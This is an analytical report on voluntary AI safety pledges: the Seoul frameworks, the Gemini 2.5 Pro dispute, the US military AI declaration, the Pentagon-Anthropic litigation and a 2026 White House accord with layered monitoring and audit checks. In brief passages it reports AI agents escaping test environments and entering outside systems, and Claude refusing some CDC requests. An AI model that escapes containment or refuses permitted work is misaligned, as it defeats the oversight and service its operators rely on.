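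By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute didn't exist when they made the promise, which suggests that keeping it depended partly on the government setting up somewhere to send the information. But Google, Meta and Microsoft had made the same promise, and Wang and colleagues found no comparable arrangement for them.

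An earlier check by MIT Technology Review found similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, its reporter Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reports to and from the public. Companies' own accounts can be more flattering. Meta, for example, claimed it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because they required companies to share something that wasn't already public.

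### What happened to the pledges after Biden

The Biden administration partly kept its side of the bargain when Biden signed the promised executive order in October 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger that officials knew at the time that voluntary pledges "alone would not be enough". But the White House set up no system to monitor the promises or tell the public how well companies kept them. Researchers who scored the companies more than a year later had to piece together the evidence from hundreds of documents.

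President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The companies' voluntary commitments formally outlasted that binding order, because nobody withdrew them and by their own terms they continued until regulation replaced them. In practice, though, the administration that had asked for them had left office. When the Trump administration wanted safety promises in September 2026, it obtained a new accord from six companies, five of which had already signed in 2023. If officials had thought the old pledges still carried weight, they could have asked those five companies to account for them.

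The revocation also gave companies an opportunity to drop the pledges quietly, and Anthropic appeared to do so. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them. Deleting the commitments did not in itself break them, and Clark's response in effect renewed them under a president who hadn't asked for them.

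Anthropic's later publications only partly fit his answer. In July 2026 Anthropic updated an online account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, which matches each practice to the relevant pledges. These pledges include the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a separate White House pledge against sexual abuse images, but not the 2023 commitments. The account still lists many of the practices Anthropic promised in 2023, such as outside red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws and published test results. Other pledges cover many of the same practices, so it is hard to tell whether the 2023 text still influences the company.

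The pledge backfired on Anthropic in a small way when an outside group used it to embarrass the company and a founder had to answer in public. Anthropic was exposed to this because it had been unusually open. A company that never lists its promises can't draw attention by deleting them. Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for publishing a page that matched its commitments to its actions, and had recommended that other developers do the same. Some of those developers may have concluded that it was safer to publish less. Anthropic faced no larger penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but deleting a web page while promising to keep the commitment would make a weak case.

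### How to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that want voluntary commitments from AI companies. The first is to make each commitment precise by stating its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise to "protect children" could cover anything from filtering training data to restricting who may open an account, so almost any company can claim to have kept it.

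They also recommend aiming commitments at particular companies or at particular stages of building and selling AI. It made little sense to ask a company that mostly uses other developers' models to guard model weights. The Biden administration had partly learned this by 2024, when its pledge against sexual abuse images gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks based on the services they run.

Third, they recommend that the public be able to verify what companies have done. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report listing its actions under each commitment. They hope such reports would also show whether companies had done anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments.

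A report after six months wouldn't by itself show whether the pledge had changed what a company did, because the company could fill it with practices it had before it signed. Requiring a similar report on the day of signing would let researchers see what had changed, though they would still have to work out whether the pledge was the reason. This would have been easy to arrange in 2023, since the White House's first round included only seven companies.

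Stricter terms might also deter companies from signing, as the Torture Convention's complaints procedure seems to have deterred the worst governments in Hathaway's study. A government would then have fewer signatures to announce, but it would learn which companies were unwilling to make promises that outsiders could check, which the 2023 commitments did not reveal.

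## The Seoul company commitments and the legislators and campaigners who invoked them

The commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check than the White House ones because they include a task with a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and most did. British parliamentarians and campaigners later accused Google of breaking these commitments over a new model.

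### What the companies promised

The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the second, each company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them, taking advice from its home government where appropriate. According to a note, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

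In the fourth paragraph, the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below those thresholds. Other parts of the text weaken this promise. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches to all eight paragraphs "evolve", as long as they publish their reasons. Because the promise is in one of those paragraphs, a company could argue that it may drop it if it explains why.

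### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines the March 2025 version of that list, from just after the deadline, with the version online late that year. Four companies joined the original sixteen after Seoul.

| What the company published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
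| --- | --- | --- |
| A framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| A framework later in 2025 | xAI, after a draft in February | Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by late 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

xAI's draft arrived in time for the Paris summit, but Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as mostly placeholders. The fuller version came out in August 2025, six months late. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

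Inflection's silence is awkward because its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that the company looked forward to discussing its framework at the French summit. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline, which fell at that summit in Paris. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published a framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had seven experts grade nine companies, and Mistral came last.

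The deadline probably did make some companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul commitments didn't prompt those. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), there were only three policies to compare in August 2024. By March 2025 seven more of the original signatories had published one, counting xAI's draft, and several did so in the days around the Paris summit. Upcoming European rules might have led some of these companies to write frameworks eventually, but they don't explain why several finished in the same few days.

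The companies' frameworks often had little substance. *The Seoul Commitment Tracker*, which The Midas Project (2025) released a week after the summit, found that most signatories had not met every part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that a company matching the best of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or judge whether it had kept its word.

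METR's comparison shows more directly how the frameworks match the Seoul text, which covers both developing and deploying a model. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI described when they would withhold a finished model but not when they would stop developing one. Cohere met the deadline with a framework that had neither type of condition, and so omitted the most demanding part of what it had signed.

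### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report with the model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests. She called the release "experimental" and said a model card, in which a developer describes how it tested a model, would follow at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

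On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google's failure to publish the card broke promises it had made at the White House and at an international summit. Google published a short card a week later, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, took up the case in Britain. Its members emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians from several parties signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI published the letter on 29 August 2025.

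The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also accused it of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable for every future release, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

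Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson said the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

It is less clear than the letter suggests that Google broke the Seoul commitments. The text requires companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't say when. It also doesn't define "deploy", so Google could call a public release experimental. The letter's signatories were in effect asking Google to accept two rules that the British and South Korean governments had left out.

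The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The eighth paragraph requires companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. The April document mentioned only "third-party external testers". That arguably counts as an explanation, but readers could not tell from it whether a government had tested the model, which is the first thing a legislator would want to know.

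Google could not plausibly have claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside the commitments, because it had advertised the model as the best available. OpenAI did make that argument about GPT-4.1 the same spring. It published no safety report for the model on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's own reasoning models were stronger. Nolan also found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's first one. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too and had picked Google because it was nearby (DeepMind has its headquarters in London).

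The letter could not have prompted Google to publish the documents, because Google had already published the card and the test results in April and what appears to be a longer technical report in late June. Press coverage may have sped up the first card. Doshi had promised it for the full launch, but Google published it while the model was still a preview, a week after Fortune's article.

The letter led Google to disclose more about its testing. Google had not answered an earlier question from the press about whether it shared the model with governments. In August, it told TIME that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute, and it named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But to show that it had kept its promise, Google had to admit that the British government's testers received the model only after its public release, although the Bletchley testing agreement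 had covered tests before release.

### Google's later releases

Google's record since then is mixed. Gallagher reports that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with its own model card, roughly what the parliamentarians had asked for. But a week earlier, on 12 February, Google had released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

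Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this increase was very large. A Google spokesperson first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The company later said it had also run extra safety tests, but did not say it had published them. Gallagher took the release of 3.1 Pro as a sign that the new mode had been running on that model all along. If so, users had an undocumented frontier model for seven days, compared with 22 days the year before.

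That is faster, but the letter may not be the reason. By 2026 California required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Those duties also give a company reason to prepare a card before launch.

### How the companies rewrote their frameworks

While outsiders were arguing about reports, the companies were changing their promises about when to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It gave "shifts in the frontier landscape" as the reason. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and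 complaints that OpenAI had made its previously required disinformation testing optional.

Anthropic made the larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, five months after Seoul, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

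Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it will maintain whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic's old policy required it to make a formal case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The February policy raised that threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the commitment to make the case.

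Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before it had any occasion to keep it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

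Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the problem would affect any company that sets a threshold and decides when its models have crossed it, which is the arrangement set out in the Seoul text.

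In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the update at first but came to approve of it. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break or reinterpret. They like that the risk reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and give its reasons for going ahead. Their main objections are that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress and that other companies could make the same retreat without publishing such reports.

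One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was much harsher, writing that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had weakened its own. It doesn't give each company's reasons, though it notes that some of the weakened pledges depend on what competitors do.

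Much of this disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would do any good. Anthropic considers the research that would be lost and the head start its rivals would gain. Williams and Freund, who approve of the update overall, say this leaves out a benefit. A leading company would give up a lot by pausing, so the pause would be a credible warning and might persuade governments to restrain everyone. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company keeps selling the model would be much less alarming.

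The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, so a company that deployed a model above its thresholds because a rival had done so would seem to be breaking its 2024 promise. But Anthropic published its reasons, as the clause on evolving approaches requires, and OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so both can say they followed the procedure. The companies' more recent support for slowing down also depends on what rivals do. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed a possible pause in 2026, provided that the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time.

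### Publishing a document and holding back a model

The framework deadline is good evidence that a pledge can make companies produce written frameworks. It is much harder to find evidence that the Seoul commitments changed a decision to train or release a model.

xAI provides the cleanest test because its August 2025 framework included a number. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have kept adjusting that model until it passed, in which case the threshold had some influence, but a score so close to the limit might equally be luck.

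OpenAI's dispute was about the wording of its framework. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. The model went on sale, and no outside body had the authority to decide first whether the safeguards applied.

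Companies do sometimes hold models back. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic restricted its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, before releasing a safeguarded successor to the public in June 2026. But the institute doesn't connect the decision to the Seoul commitments, and a company has obvious reasons to restrict such a tool, whatever it signed two years earlier.

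The older Anthropic policy does seem to have constrained the company in another way. Karnofsky describes how much effort staff put into building the required safeguards, and Anthropic says the policy forced that work. This supports the idea that a specific promise can change what a company builds. But Anthropic made that promise eight months before the Seoul summit, without a government deadline, and later weakened it when the next set of requirements looked too expensive.

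Of the possible channels, reputation had the most effect. Well-known companies facing a public deadline mostly published what they had promised, and when journalists noticed that Google's model card was missing, it appeared within days. Sixty parliamentarians obtained a few facts about testing through domestic political pressure. Neither channel had comparable success with the more demanding promise to stop. Journalists can report a missing document more easily than they can tell whether a company has set a threshold too high or tested a model too gently.

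### What the sponsoring governments did

The British and South Korean governments gave themselves no role in checking whether signatories kept the commitments. Their official page lists the signatories, including more organisations that joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It does not show which of them published a framework, so anyone who wants to know has to rely on METR and other non-profits.

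On the day of the signing, Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that companies had reportedly not provided the model access promised at Bletchley. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). In the Gemini case, neither TIME nor Nolan reports any action by either government against Google. The AI Security Institute tested the model, but Google decided when it could start.

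The sponsors also had limited leverage. The Seoul text suggests that companies share details too sensitive to publish with their "home government", meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered. Only two of the original sixteen signatories, Naver and Samsung, are headquartered in South Korea, and none is headquartered in Britain, although Google's AI laboratory is there. For most of the others, the home government was the United States, which did not sponsor the commitments and by 2025 had a president with little interest in them.

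Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary after the 2024 election, had said during the campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME links the delay in Labour's AI bill to the government's wish to align itself with the Trump administration. Miller used the Gemini episode to call for "real regulation" instead of company pledges, but when the letter came out that August, there was no government bill that MPs could amend to add such a requirement.

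## The US declaration on military AI, a pledge by a government about its own conduct

In Washington in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, governments collected promises from companies but promised little themselves. The US government, by contrast, wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and promised to follow it. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over autonomous weapons and surveillance in 2026, the Declaration was an obvious document for the company to quote, but Anthropic's main appeal brief doesn't cite it. The judge who ruled in the company's favour didn't cite it either.

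### What the United States promised

The State Department unveiled a first version of the declaration in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. According to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, that version had a clause on keeping AI out of the use of nuclear weapons. The clause was one of the few that ruled anything out, and it does not appear in the final text from November 2023.

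*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the final text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration, which contains ten measures. Among other things, states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train users not to over-trust the machine, give each system "explicit, well-defined uses", test it rigorously within those uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so.

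The measures cover many uses of AI besides weapons, which Steene and Jenks say include payroll software, promotion decisions and the analysis of surveillance data. But the declaration doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and it doesn't mention surveillance of a country's own citizens. Each state decides for itself how much care, testing and disclosure is "appropriate". One measure requires systems to be auditable, but only by the state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks say it isn't meant to allow outside audits.

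The United States had to change little to follow the Declaration because much of it came from American rules. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles for AI. Their example of senior oversight is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, under which senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive is a binding internal order for Pentagon staff, whereas the Declaration is a looser version of the same idea for other governments to adopt. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure of depth, the Declaration was a shallow promise for the United States, though it may have been deeper for a country with no such rules. The stated aim in the American fact sheet was to build international support for norms, so the US government probably meant to change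 other militaries more than its own.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and 54 by March 2024. That month, Akin Gump reports, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. The purpose of this process was to share good practice, not to examine whether states had broken their pledges, though it could have grown into something like the Helsinki review meetings.

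The Trump administration has shown less interest in the Declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a United Nations committee, claims that the country sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejects international control of AI. It never mentions the Declaration, which would have been the natural evidence for its claim. The State Department has also merged its arms control bureau, which issued the Declaration, into a larger one, as DiNanno (2026), the official in charge of the reorganisation, told the Senate.

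### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The summit in The Hague began a separate series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Each meeting produced its own non-binding text. The REAIM meeting in Seoul took place four months after the Seoul AI summit.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
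| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Declined | Declined |

As reported, the United States and China both declined the last text. Neither is among the 45 countries listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The number has grown since the summit. About a third of the countries attending agreed to the text on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), and RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counted 40 three weeks later.

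China took part in the meeting, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes its delegation promoting "human-centered" military AI. China had also stayed out of the American Declaration in 2023. Analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post at the time that Beijing preferred multilateral talks to limits on its military options.

The American refusal is harder to reconcile with the Declaration, in which endorsing states promised to "support other appropriate efforts" towards responsible military AI. But the US government could say that it didn't consider the Spanish text appropriate. Other governments weren't in a strong position to object. Several delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreements.

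### Anthropic's two restrictions

Later that month the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the press had been covering since January, reached a crisis. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under a usage policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic could neither see what the military did with Claude nor enforce the policy by technical means.

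In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

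On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order appeared in a section of his memorandum headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", where he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The Declaration also has "responsible" in its title, so Hegseth was redefining a word that his government had asked more than fifty others to agree on.

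Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress had created with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Within days, the government formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

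### The government's case

The government first argues that decisions about how the military operates belong to the president, whom voters elect, and Congress, which makes the law. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits is taking a power nobody gave it. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in a statement, reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, that operational control belongs to the president and the department.

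Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, also worried that a commander couldn't safely depend on calling the company in the middle of an operation. He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

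The government argued that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a developer that trains its values into a model could put a hidden restriction into the next version, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. Government lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. They argued that Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, including its use of the press, had led the Pentagon to lose trust in it, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about security. They also said that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately address the risk of having Anthropic as a subcontractor.

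The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts it may do. The same argument is a much weaker reason to call the company a security risk, since a real saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet. The worry about future versions is more serious, because developers do train models to refuse requests and outsiders can't easily find every refusal. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

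### Two laws and two results

The laws behind the two designations have similar purposes but different definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
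| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. Much of her evidence came from the government's own behaviour. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation after Hegseth had announced the result. Government lawyers also dropped their claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

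The appeals court in Washington had leaned towards the government since April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of AI procurement during an active war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training restrictions into Claude amounted to "manipulating" it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The supplier's motive didn't matter under this law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

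The different definitions therefore explain much, but not all, of the split. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Judge Lin had accepted, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies may still use it.

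### Why the Declaration went unused

The Declaration played no visible part in Anthropic's case or in the judgment the company won. Judge Lin's 59-page order never mentions it, and the list of authorities in Anthropic's appeal brief includes neither the Declaration nor Directive 3000.09. A member of Congress, or one of the dozens of outside groups and individuals that supported the company in court, may have cited the Declaration.

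The declaration's lack of legal force can't be the whole explanation. A state's public promise can sometimes bind it under international law, but this text expressly creates no new obligations, and the courts were deciding whether the government had followed American statutes and the Constitution. Campaigners still used another non-binding text, however. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations General Assembly resolution on military AI.

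The Declaration also didn't match Anthropic's two restrictions, because it doesn't cover domestic surveillance and it allows autonomous weapons. The government could even have cited it to argue that the Pentagon already had safeguards and didn't need a supplier's.

Two of the measures would have helped Anthropic. States promised to give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and to test it within those uses. Steene and Jenks warn that the less well defined a use is, the more likely a system is to do something nobody intended. Amodei made nearly the same argument when he said that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous warfare, and a contract for "all lawful uses" barely defines the use at all. But signing such a contract wouldn't have broken the promise by itself, because the Pentagon could still have defined and tested each use internally before deployment.

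Anthropic may have had a tactical reason to avoid the subject. It told the courts that it did not want to run military operations and was only resisting an unfair label. Accusing the Pentagon of breaking an international pledge on military AI would have strengthened the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto.

The Declaration also lacked most of what had made the Helsinki Final Act useful to dissidents. It had no scheduled review of each state's record and no monitors to collect complaints. The governments best placed to raise the matter were US allies, and some of them had hesitated that same month to sign a joint text without the United States.

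The Pentagon fought hard against the contract terms, even though Amodei said he knew of no operation they had obstructed. It had no comparable reason to fight the Declaration, which let the Pentagon make every judgement about its own conduct.

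## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety accord at the White House with President Trump and the leaders of five other companies. Four days earlier, the appeals court in Washington had ruled against Anthropic. On the day of the signing, one senator tried to pass a binding law on frontier models and another stopped him, so the accord is a good test of whether a pledge can forestall a law.

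### A private order, then a public accord

The administration had already set up one voluntary arrangement that year. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order suggesting that AI companies share their newest models with the federal government for a 30-day review before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that he signed it in private and without notice, and that even this mild proposal met resistance inside the administration.

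The government kept the terms of the review confidential. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework behind the order, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Outsiders can't hold anyone to a text they haven't read, whereas Soviet dissidents could quote the Helsinki Final Act because Soviet newspapers had printed it.

Over the summer, AI agents from several developers got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some of the developers were by then asking for more oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate one another. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing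 an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, and that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives.

According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Trump led the opposition to the companies' calls for government oversight, and on 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Fifteen days later he sponsored an agreement with some of the same executives.

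### Four layers and six signatures

The text is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". It is 308 words long by the count of AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter. It describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they follow human intentions) during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
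2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If an agent in a test finds a route to the internet, the first layer should detect it. If that layer fails, the internal team should find out why and repair it. If the team misses the fault or plays it down, the auditor, who doesn't answer to the people who built the layer, should catch it. The board committee should then hear about the fault from someone other than the managers who want to ship the model.

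The auditor's job under the accord differs from most outside testing of AI so far. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes evaluations of what a model can do from evaluations of a company's safety protocols, and the accord calls for the latter. A company can pay outsiders to attack a model before release without letting anyone check whether its own monitoring works.

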